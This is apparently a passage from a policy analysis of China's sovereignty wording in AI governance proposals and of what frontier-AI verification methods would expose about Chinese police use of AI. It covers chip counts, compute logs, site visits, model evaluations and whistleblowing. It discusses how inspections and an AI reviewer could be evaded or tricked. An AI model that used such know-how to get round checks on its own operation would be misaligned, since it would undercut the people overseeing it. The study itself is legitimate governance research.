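Beijing added 11 entities to its Unreliable Entity List in April 2025, on the day it retaliated against President Trump's tariffs. It accused them of military cooperation with Taiwan, which it considers the most sensitive of its internal affairs, but later suspended the penalties as part of the bargain. Either Beijing was willing to suspend a penalty for interference over Taiwan in return for trade concessions, or it had used Taiwan as a pretext for a penalty that was really about tariffs. The second possibility is very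 close to what Geng accused Washington of doing with human rights.

Non-interference may be more than a slogan, since a government can sincerely object to something and still decide that punishing it would do itself too much harm. Both sides eased economic pressure in the bargain, but each kept its position on Xinjiang. The August measures against the six American organisations do not appear among the Chinese suspensions, and Washington did not suspend its Xinjiang-related entity listings or its forced-labour list.

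Beijing did secure some help for the surveillance companies, since the suspension of the Affiliates Rule benefits their unlisted subsidiaries. In 2019 China demanded that Washington withdraw the listings immediately, but even then it did not make withdrawal a condition for trade talks. At the briefing where he made that demand, foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang confirmed that Vice Premier Liu He would fly to Washington that week to negotiate.

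## Sovereignty and non-interference in China's AI proposals

China has also written sovereignty into its proposals for governing AI worldwide. Xi Jinping announced the first of these, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a forum in Beijing in October 2023. It is a non-binding statement of principles, but Beijing still stands by it. The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission, reproduces the text.

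Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan prohibits outsiders from examining Chinese AI. Such a ban would have given the channel hypothesis direct support in official documents. Most of the sovereignty clauses concern what foreigners may do with AI in another country, not whether they may check how that country's laboratories train their models.

### The 2023 Initiative

The table lists the passages in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that bear on sovereignty or outside scrutiny.

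| What China asks for or opposes | Whom this would restrain |
|---|---|
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws when providing them with AI | Companies and governments that supply AI abroad |
| No use of AI to manipulate opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs | Anyone who uses AI against another state |
| No "exclusive groups" or "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI | Governments that impose export controls or sanctions |
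| AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Developers |
| International rules by consensus, with respect for differences in national policies and practices | Governments that negotiate the rules |

The clause on suppliers contains a demand that most governments already make. A Chinese company offering a chatbot in Germany would have to obey German privacy law. An American company offering one in China would have to follow Chinese rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", as Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The Chinese text goes slightly further than the English by adding that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. A company selling face-recognition software to police in Xinjiang would comply with this clause by obeying local law. The clause does not apply to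 a foreign inspector who supplies nothing.

The interference clause is about interference carried out with AI. It would cover a foreign government that flooded Chinese social media with machine-written posts, but not a researcher who reads police purchase notices. Whether it covers a researcher who uses AI is less clear, and an official who shared Global Times' view of Altana's supply-chain tracing could stretch the clause to include such work. The Chinese version opposes exploiting a "technological advantage" in AI for these purposes, which is a clearer reference to the United States than the English wording.

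Only the clause on coercive measures deals directly with sanctions, and here too the Chinese and English versions differ. In Chinese, Beijing opposes "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The English omits the adverb both times. The adverb leaves room for governments, including China's, to defend restrictions they consider justified.

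Beijing also asks developers to build AI that others can review and monitor, but does not specify who should review it. A system with foreign reviewers would satisfy this request, and so would an entirely domestic one, since Chinese regulators already review models.

The consensus clause matters most for oversight because, if every state must agree to a rule, China can block any inspection scheme it dislikes. But the clause limits only how states make rules, so it would still allow a treaty with intrusive inspections if China agreed to them. In the same document, Beijing supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal of outside involvement, though supporting discussions commits it to very little.

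Under the Initiative, developers should avoid discrimination based on ethnicity or belief when they collect data and design algorithms. This standard is awkward for Beijing because the "Uyghur alarm" that Huawei tested in 2018 would plainly fail it. The Initiative provides no way to complain about such a failure, so the standard gives Uyghurs no practical protection.

### The Action Plan and the new organisation

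The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, lists respect for national sovereignty among its guiding principles. The principle appears again in a passage about building a digital governance system with the UN as the "main channel". The plan's 13 points do not mention interference in internal affairs or unilateral coercive measures. On trade restrictions, the plan only calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

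The plan is milder than the 2023 text, even though Washington had put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List earlier that year. Perhaps Beijing wanted a document that foreign companies and governments could support without taking sides against the United States.

The plan is also more specific about safety, proposing a system for testing AI risks, shared threat information, and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Under mutual recognition, a Chinese laboratory could test a model in China and a foreign regulator would accept the result, much as many countries accept one another's product certificates. The regulator would need confidence in the laboratory's methods but would not have to send anyone to see the training data or the customer list. This would suit a government that wanted credit for safety without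 letting inspectors in. However, the plan presents mutual recognition as help for developing countries, so Beijing may not have been considering rival powers' checks on frontier training at all.

For government use of AI, the plan recommends regular safety assessments and gives healthcare, education and transport as examples. It does not mention policing.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States did not sign. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Xinhua, members will act on the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and joint consultation, and joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints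 on any country's AI development.

Xinhua attributed this account to unnamed sources, so "unnecessary" may be an official's reassurance rather than a treaty term. The word still allows constraints that members consider necessary. Because sovereign equality is a principle, each member could plausibly claim the right to decide for itself which constraints are necessary.

The functions reported so far for WAICO do not include inspection. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of communications agencies from former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Xinhua's account of the priorities adds training for developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and defending the principles of the UN Charter. Since those principles include sovereign equality and limits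 on UN intervention in domestic matters, members could invoke non-interference even if WAICO's own rules did not state it explicitly.

WAICO could still acquire other functions. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, noted after the signing that WAICO had not settled its leadership and governance. Xinhua reported that by November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) reported Russia's acceptance later that month.

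China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued another initiative around the time of the conference, this one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by five specialists, Costigan points to its section on "respecting diverse governance models". The phrase resembles the 2023 clause on national policies and practices, but it has a more practical meaning when applied to agents. Sacks, another contributor, describes conference sessions on whether agents from different countries could work together and which technical standards should apply. An agent built under American rules might book hotels or sign contracts in China, and somebody has to decide whose rules it follows. Respect for diverse models could be an answer to that problem, or it could equally be a request that foreigners stop criticising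 how China regulates AI. Neither amounts to a refusal to let outsiders check a training run.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the WAICO signing. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) calls for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and later for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, considers this Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

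Immediately after the first of these passages, Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi does not name the United States, export controls or the Entity List, but the connection is a safe inference because Chinese officials routinely use the phrase when they condemn American technology restrictions. They mean that Washington treats ordinary commercial products as military threats so that it can hold back Chinese companies. On this view, a listing over alleged military ties or a ban on advanced chips is trade protection presented as security policy. In February 2025, after several governments barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson made much the same complaint. The complaint therefore covered AI software as well as chips well before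 Xi made it at the conference.

Governments can also easily turn this complaint against Beijing. Under the 2023 Initiative, suppliers should obey local law, and a local law may exclude DeepSeek. Xi has promoted a very broad idea of national security at home since 2014, and the generative AI rules that Wang describes forbid content that endangers national security or damages the national image. An American company excluded from China under those rules could also say that Beijing was overstretching the concept.

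The phrase fits the Xinjiang-related entity listings poorly, since BIS generally justified those on human rights grounds, not national security. If Xi's main grievance were punishment for surveillance, he would more naturally have attacked human rights as a pretext, as Geng did in 2019. Xi's speech does not mention human rights, sovereignty or interference. The closest it comes is a warning that AI should not undermine the uniqueness of different countries' cultures. A month later, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, went through the speech point by point at a UN meeting in Xi'an. When discussing the passage on culture, Sun added that AI must "fully respect the sovereignty of all countries" (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026).

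Some analysts think Beijing makes cooperation on safety conditional on access to technology. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* drew that conclusion in 2024, partly from a speech in which Premier Li Qiang said controls on technology must not become a way to "restrict or contain other countries". Xi paired the two demands, which is compatible with such a bargain, but he did not offer one. Such a bargain would concern access to chips and would not address Hikvision's record in Xinjiang.

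It is also somewhat unclear what Xi means by control. Arcesati notes that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that Xi may not share foreign researchers' worries about AI systems pursuing their own aims. Lu, also writing for DigiChina, sees a real shift, because Chinese models are now close enough to the frontier for their risks to matter to Beijing. If control includes what a chatbot says about Xinjiang, an inspector checking how a laboratory controls its model would end up examining censorship.

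### What China was already saying before the sanctions

The principle of non-interference dates from the 1950s, and China was applying it to digital technology long before October 2019. In a 2010 white paper, the government declared that the internet within China fell under Chinese sovereignty. Xi developed this idea into "cyber sovereignty" at an internet conference in December 2015. China Brief quotes his claim that every country may choose its own "model of cyber regulation". Earlier that year, China, Russia and four Central Asian states submitted a draft code of conduct for information security to the UN. They asked states not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs, and warned against countries exploiting a dominant position in technology.

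| Idea | Before October 2019 | In AI proposals since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses its own rules | Xi's 2015 speech | Respect for differences in policies and practices |
| States must not interfere by means of technology | The 2015 draft code | Opposition to using AI to intervene in internal affairs |
| Strong states must not exploit their lead | The 2015 draft code | "Technological advantage" in the Chinese text of 2023 |
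| Sanctions must not disrupt technology supply | General objections to sanctions | A specific clause on the AI supply chain |
| States must not overstretch national security | Complaints about the treatment of Huawei | Xi's 2026 speech |

The first three ideas come from earlier texts, and China had applied the first to AI before the Xinjiang listings. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles for AI governance, one of which called for an international framework that fully respected each country's own principles and practices. The 2023 clause is almost the same. Washington had already listed Huawei by June 2019, but the internet texts of 2010 and 2015 predate the sanctions.

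The other two ideas are old complaints about trade that Beijing has moved into its AI proposals, most likely because of the chip controls of October 2022, which Washington pressed other countries to copy. Those controls affected every Chinese AI laboratory, whereas the Xinjiang listings affected only the entities they named. Washington tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The timing is probably a coincidence, since diplomats would have drafted the text earlier, but the original controls had already been in force for a year.

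China's AI proposals contain no clause against using human rights as an excuse to restrict AI companies, though one would expect such a clause if the Xinjiang listings had shaped them. The closest passages are the 2023 clause against "drawing ideological lines" and the claim that countries have equal rights to AI whatever their "social system". Both would cover human rights sanctions, but they would also cover American efforts to build technology alliances of democracies, which gave Beijing a more obvious reason to write them.

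Chinese diplomats may have left human rights out on purpose. They wanted as many governments as possible to support the Initiative, and a reference to Xinjiang would have invited an argument. A text on data security that China proposed in September 2020, less than a year after the listings, fits this explanation. It called on states to oppose mass surveillance of other states but did not address domestic surveillance. Still, a possibly deliberate omission is weak evidence that anyone was thinking about the listings.

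The term "AI sovereignty" has a similar history. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, warned in April 2019 that AI would affect the equality of strong and weak states. In 2020, two Chinese scholars defined AI sovereignty as a country's right to regulate AI internally as it sees fit. China Brief found that, as of 2024, Chinese leaders and policy documents had hardly used the term, although it reported that officials had endorsed the idea. Any comparison of Beijing's position before and after October 2019 therefore depends mostly on texts about the internet. Beijing had published very little about global AI governance before the sanctions began, so nobody can know what it would have written without them.

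### Critics and supporters

Wang argues that China's proposals are meant to strengthen the Communist Party's rule at home and spread authoritarian government abroad. In them, China gives states authority over AI and asks them to protect privacy, but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. Wang expects international protection of those rights to weaken if enough governments adopt this wording. A government that endorsed the principle that each state sets its own AI rules would also find it harder to object to AI-assisted policing in Xinjiang.

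The sovereignty wording has spread beyond China's own proposals. Wang finds it in a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which calls "digital sovereignty and the right to development" central to AI governance. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, leaders of that Eurasian security group agreed to develop AI partnerships "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". In a China-Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027, African governments also promised support on China's "core interests", a term that includes Taiwan. That is a general diplomatic promise, so it shows more about the political commitments that accompany the sovereignty wording than about AI.

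Wang's best evidence is the contrast between Beijing's pledges against bias and its use of algorithms to police minorities. Wang's complaint that China did not sign the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights is less persuasive, since China had not taken part in negotiating it. The critics are probably right that sovereignty language makes domestic repression harder to criticise. It is harder to show that this is its main purpose, because the same language also helps China's exporters and its campaign against chip controls. If Beijing does use the language to deflect criticism, it began doing so before Washington punished anyone over Xinjiang. It already wanted no foreign say in its internet censorship in 2010, so its wariness of outsiders did not start with sanctions.

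Many governments welcome the language of sovereignty for reasons that have little to do with China's police. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president praises China's leadership in setting up WAICO. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI. Xinhua had good reason to choose flattering remarks, but concern about who controls AI is also common outside China and its partners. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls control over AI within a country's own borders a "widely shared priority". Zhang and Chen (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, use Brazil and Indonesia to argue that a state-led "sovereign AI" policy can make developing countries less dependent on foreign technology and give them more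 say over the rules. Brazil and Indonesia are both democracies, so a wish to hide repression is not the obvious explanation for their interest.

US policy has also added to the appeal of AI sovereignty. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a US order that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. The administration soon reversed the order, but American technology executives feared it would hurt their efforts to sell AI abroad. If a ministry in Jakarta had built its services on those models, the order would have given it a stronger reason to want AI sovereignty than anything in Xi's speech.

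China may not offer more independence. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a country that adopts Chinese models may end up depending on Chinese designs and hardware. Costigan doubts that Beijing would extend its respect for cultural diversity to Taiwan, which is building a language model with its own government data and traditional characters. Supporters can also seek protection from both great powers and criticism. Belarus and Tajikistan, both founding members of WAICO, have authoritarian governments that could use either.

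Open models offer firmer protection than the diplomatic texts. A government that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own computers, even if Washington and Beijing both object. This protection covers only models already released, and Arcesati cites reports that China may restrict foreign access to future ones.

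## What oversight of frontier training would reveal about AI use at home

China's AI proposals leave room for outside checks on how its laboratories train models. Whether Beijing has reason to fear such checks depends on what outsiders would learn from them, which is the third link of the channel hypothesis. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on what they now call super intelligence and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither comes close to inspection, so most of the evidence on this link comes from research on how inspections might work.

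The answer varies a great deal with the method. Unfortunately for negotiators, governments could start using some of the most revealing methods soonest.

### What there is to find

Much of China's system for controlling AI models' output is public. The rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require adherence to "core socialist values", which The Washington Times (2025) calls a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a model before it has to register anything.

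Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out the tests. It listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates core socialist values, such as calls for separatism or for overthrowing the political system. Its main thresholds were these:

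- Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- The company puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer.

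The last set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass with a model that avoids politics altogether. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this one in November 2025.

The regulator also publishes lists of registered services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. An inspector would therefore already know that Chinese models are censored, and roughly how. Companies keep private their test questions, their lists of blocked keywords (the 2024 standard called for at least 10,000), the material they removed from the training data and anything officials told them privately. A full keyword list would show in detail what the authorities worry about.

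Information about customers is more sensitive, because BIS could list a model developer for supplying the police, as it listed Beijing Zhongdun. Military customers are at least as risky. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) joint report with the select committee on China includes an annex on Zhipu, which BIS had already listed, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

Laboratories may also have secrets unrelated to the Chinese state. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Traces of those outputs could remain in the training data. Some laboratories may also have chips that reached China illegally. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or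 tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A company that relied on smuggled chips or copied outputs would want to keep inspectors out even if it had never dealt with the police.

### Chips, records and buildings

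Most proposals start with chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or a chip could prove its location remotely by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. This method might reveal only the chip's general location, but it would probably require new or modified chips with better protection against tampering.

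Neither method shows what the chips are doing. But a visiting inspector would see what kind of chips they were and could probably read their serial numbers, which might lead back to the original buyer. A count could therefore expose a smuggling route without revealing anything about the police. To get Beijing to agree to a count, Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone over chips already in China.

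Counting a data centre's chips shows how much computing it could do. To show that nobody used it for a forbidden training run, the operator can record how many chips each job used and for how long. Inspectors then check a sample of jobs, for instance by re-running part of one on computers that both sides trust, and add up the hours. The data centre passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. To do this, inspectors need the size and length of each job but not the customer's name. Re-running a job is more intrusive because they also need its code and data, which would be a problem if the sample included police work.

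The threshold for monitoring determines how often this would happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave out most police systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a much stricter agreement. It would ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A provincial police force that ran a language model over its files could well need more than that, and would then have to move the system into a monitored facility or hide it. The draft does not address human rights in China, but it could still bring inspectors into buildings that house police computers.

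Under the same draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, to compare the machines with the declared numbers and look for undeclared ones. They would also see the names on doors and equipment, the contractors coming and going, and perhaps where the cables led. Researchers at C4ADS had to piece together from outside this kind of information about Xinjiang's data centres.

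### Code, data, models and staff

A laboratory can also improve its models by finding better algorithms, so some proposals would restrict research as well as computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to verify or support such restrictions, including resident auditors, search warrants and reviews of training code and data. Inspectors would need to know only whether a method or dataset was forbidden, but reviewing a Chinese laboratory's files could give them more direct evidence of domestic AI use than most other methods could. The files might contain the filters that remove banned topics and thousands of model answers to political questions. If the laboratory had adapted a model for the police by training it on police reports, the data would include those reports.

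Model evaluation means giving the finished model questions or tasks and recording the results. An agreement might require evaluators to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They would also have to confirm that the laboratory had given them the right model. With the same access, they could just as easily ask the model about Xinjiang.

Interviews and whistleblowing could help enforce almost any rule, because people know about more than one subject. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and suggest keeping them narrow in scope and out of public view. Scher also suggests offering whistleblowers money, and asylum for them and their families. Beijing would probably find that very hard to accept, because leaked documents and Uyghurs in exile have supplied much of the evidence about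 Xinjiang, and an asylum programme for engineers could produce more leaks and more exiles. Scher adds that an engineer's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would reassure Beijing, but engineers would be less likely to admit anything if a Chinese official were in the room.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What the agreement needs | What else it could disclose |
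|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Chips in a building | Their number and type | Smuggled chips, the owner |
| Remote location check | Response times | Rough location | Little else |
| Records of computing use | A log of jobs, some of them re-run | Enough verified hours to rule out a forbidden run | Customers, and the code and data of re-run jobs |
| Site inspection | Machines and their surroundings | No undeclared chips | Police or military tenants, contractors |
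| Code and data checks | Training methods and material | Whether either breaks a rule | Censorship filters, police data, copied American outputs |
| Model evaluation | Answers and completed tasks | Dangerous abilities | Political answers, signs of special training |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whatever people choose to tell | Evidence of a hidden project | Anything the person knows |

### A hypothetical data centre with a police customer

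The following case is invented. A data centre in western China has 10,000 AI chips. For 90 days a laboratory uses 9,000 of them to train a large model. The regional public security bureau rents 500 to run an older model from the same laboratory, which summarises police reports and searches messages for signs of dissent. Several businesses use the other 500. China has joined an agreement that limits any one training run to 21 million chip-hours, and nobody breaks it. (Real proposals usually limit the number of calculations, since some chips are faster than others.)

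Inspectors count 10,000 chips. They notice that some of the serial numbers belong to a batch sold to a company in Malaysia, but they learn nothing about the police. A remote location check would have shown only that the chips were somewhere in western China.

Over ninety days, or 2,160 hours, the whole data centre could provide 21.6 million chip-hours, slightly more than the limit. The declared training run used 19.44 million, which is 1.56 million below the limit. The police chips and the businesses' chips could each have secretly added 1.08 million to the run, so it would have exceeded the limit only if both groups had contributed. Once the inspectors have verified what the businesses were doing, they can leave the police chips unexamined, and the log can list the bureau as "Customer B".

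This works only because the police use so few chips, and because the inspectors have other ways to make sure that no chips elsewhere were used in the run. If the bureau had rented all 1,000 remaining chips, they could have supplied 2.16 million chip-hours, and the inspectors would have needed some assurance that those hours did not go to the run. Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting how much data can pass between a group of chips and the outside, which could provide that assurance. The police chips could still send out written answers, but they could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the connections but would not need to read any police files.

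A site visit partly undoes this discretion, because Customer B's machines stand behind a locked door with a police guard and the inspectors can guess who the customer is. The bureau could have avoided this by renting chips in a different building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

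Suppose the laboratory has also trained its new model on 40,000 police reports, hoping to win the bureau's next contract. Inspectors who read the training data would find the reports. An evaluation of the model's knowledge of biology and hacking would probably not reveal them, though an evaluator who gave the model a sample police file might notice that it filled in the bureau's risk form unprompted. An engineer who confirmed in an interview that the run had used 19.44 million chip-hours might also mention the police project.

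Even though the laboratory has never broken the agreement, BIS could put it on the Entity List for helping the police violate human rights if an American inspector passed on what they learned from the data or the engineer. In this case the third link holds for data checks and interviews, partly holds for site visits, and fails for chip counts and properly anonymised records.

### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

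Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover that work anyway. One of their schemes involves installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Computers there could test claims without showing the underlying information to either side.

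The hardware could be network taps that intercept the data chips exchange, sensors that measure things such as power use, or a secure processor beside each chip that compares the contents of its memory with the job the operator declared. Inspectors would receive a result, not the raw data. Beijing would still have to allow a device inside a police system that could read police data, and trust it not to pass the data on. The police might prefer a limit on their connections, since that does not require anyone to read the data.

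Inspectors can also agree in advance to answer only certain questions. Scher describes an AI reviewer that would read all of a laboratory's code and documents but report only possible breaches of the agreement. In the hypothetical case, it would read the 40,000 police reports but not mention them. It is difficult to ensure that the review happens whenever it should and that nobody can trick the reviewer.

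Confidential computation protects information while a computer is using it. Part of a chip runs only programs that both sides have approved and prevents even the machine's owner from reading the contents. A laboratory could supply its model and a foreign evaluator its tests without either seeing the other's material. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government.

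Monitoring would still reveal that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is. A yes-or-no answer can also be damaging if the question is "Does the training data contain police files?", so the choice of questions matters at least as much as the cryptography.

Harack and colleagues recommend that tests of AI models combine transparent infrastructure with secret questions, presumably because a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them. But if Beijing could not see the questions, it could not be sure that none of them were political. An institution trusted by both Washington and Beijing would have to check them, and it is hard to think of one.

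Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a serious violation if a party refused to cooperate. If they did, a laboratory that refused to answer questions to hide a police contract would look the same as one hiding a forbidden training run. Beijing would have to choose between revealing the contract and appearing to cheat on the agreement.

Many of these protections are still proposals. Visits, interviews, whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence gathering and basic records of computing use either exist already or could start fairly quickly. Some security features are common in today's chips, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable network taps and small computing clusters that both sides could secure still needed to be developed. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five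 years of serious effort.

An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people. This doesn't worry Scher and Thiergart much, since greater access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for missing technology. But that is the least attractive solution for a government worried about what inspectors might notice. Waiting for better hardware would reduce the exposure but leave frontier training unchecked in the meantime. Some Chinese specialists evidently think the problem is worth working on. Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying and other Chinese researchers co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. They wrote as researchers, and their participation does not commit Beijing to anything.

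### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has already used one of these methods, model evaluation, on leading Chinese models, and its tests covered more than safety. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks, or sets of standard tests. Most of these measured abilities such as programming and mathematics, or how easily an attacker could misuse the model.

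In one part of the evaluation, CAISI gave the models a dataset of "politically sensitive questions," as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it, and counted the inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models did. That ratio compares the two groups but does not show how often a user would encounter propaganda, especially since CAISI chose subjects on which Beijing has an official line.

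In December 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Its Chinese score was much the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with its earlier figures.

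Other testers found less difference between languages. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots and got almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. This may be because of the choice of questions, or because a company can add filters to its own chatbot that are absent from the model people download.

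The political test followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with party talking points. The State and Commerce Departments had also been testing models with a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to a US government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, so Beijing was unlikely to see the evaluators as neutral.

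Washington did not need China's permission for any of this. DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the evaluators downloaded the Chinese models' weights from a public website and ran the models on their own servers. They did not have to contact Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu.

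That assessment covers the model's abilities, its resistance to attack, and how readily it helps with hacking or answers sensitive questions about biology, but it contains no political test. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May covers only ability and cost. July's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British government's AI security institute, covers only hacking. The method had hardly changed, so an evaluator can clearly keep to safety questions. But CAISI narrowed its tests by choice, and no agreement prevents it from asking the political questions again.

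Some American politicians want it to. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them (Khanna 2026). The reason for the change is unclear. CAISI had lost two leaders since April, and it had been slow to publish before. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

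European governments and private groups have continued the political testing:

- Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek concealed important information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonian security, according to Cook, who also describes two other European assessments.
- Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots often simply declined to answer.
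- In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a Central European institute reports that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, even when the question concerned another country. DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.
- Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes developers who built on Chinese models and struggled to remove the official guidance.

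These tests show how Chinese models respond to political subjects, but very little about who uses the models in China. An evaluator can find that a model avoids questions about Xinjiang without learning whether the police there have ever used it. BIS does not appear to have listed any company for its model's political answers.

For models with public weights, an inspection agreement would add almost nothing to what foreigners can already learn about censorship. Beijing has so far tolerated this exposure, and has even encouraged companies to publish their models because it wants them to spread abroad. That could change if Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access that it has reportedly considered. If the weights stayed in China, foreign evaluators would need permission or access to a commercial service to test the models. An agreement that gave evaluators the weights could then expose political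 controls that would otherwise be much harder to study.

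## Inspections China has accepted and investigations it has refused

Beijing does not treat every foreign inspection as interference in its internal affairs. International inspectors have checked Chinese nuclear and chemical plants for decades, usually without a public dispute. But in 2021 China refused to let the World Health Organization (WHO) audit laboratories in Wuhan, and in 2022 it campaigned to stop a UN body from debating Xinjiang. Inspections of frontier AI training would share some features with both groups.

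### Nuclear plants

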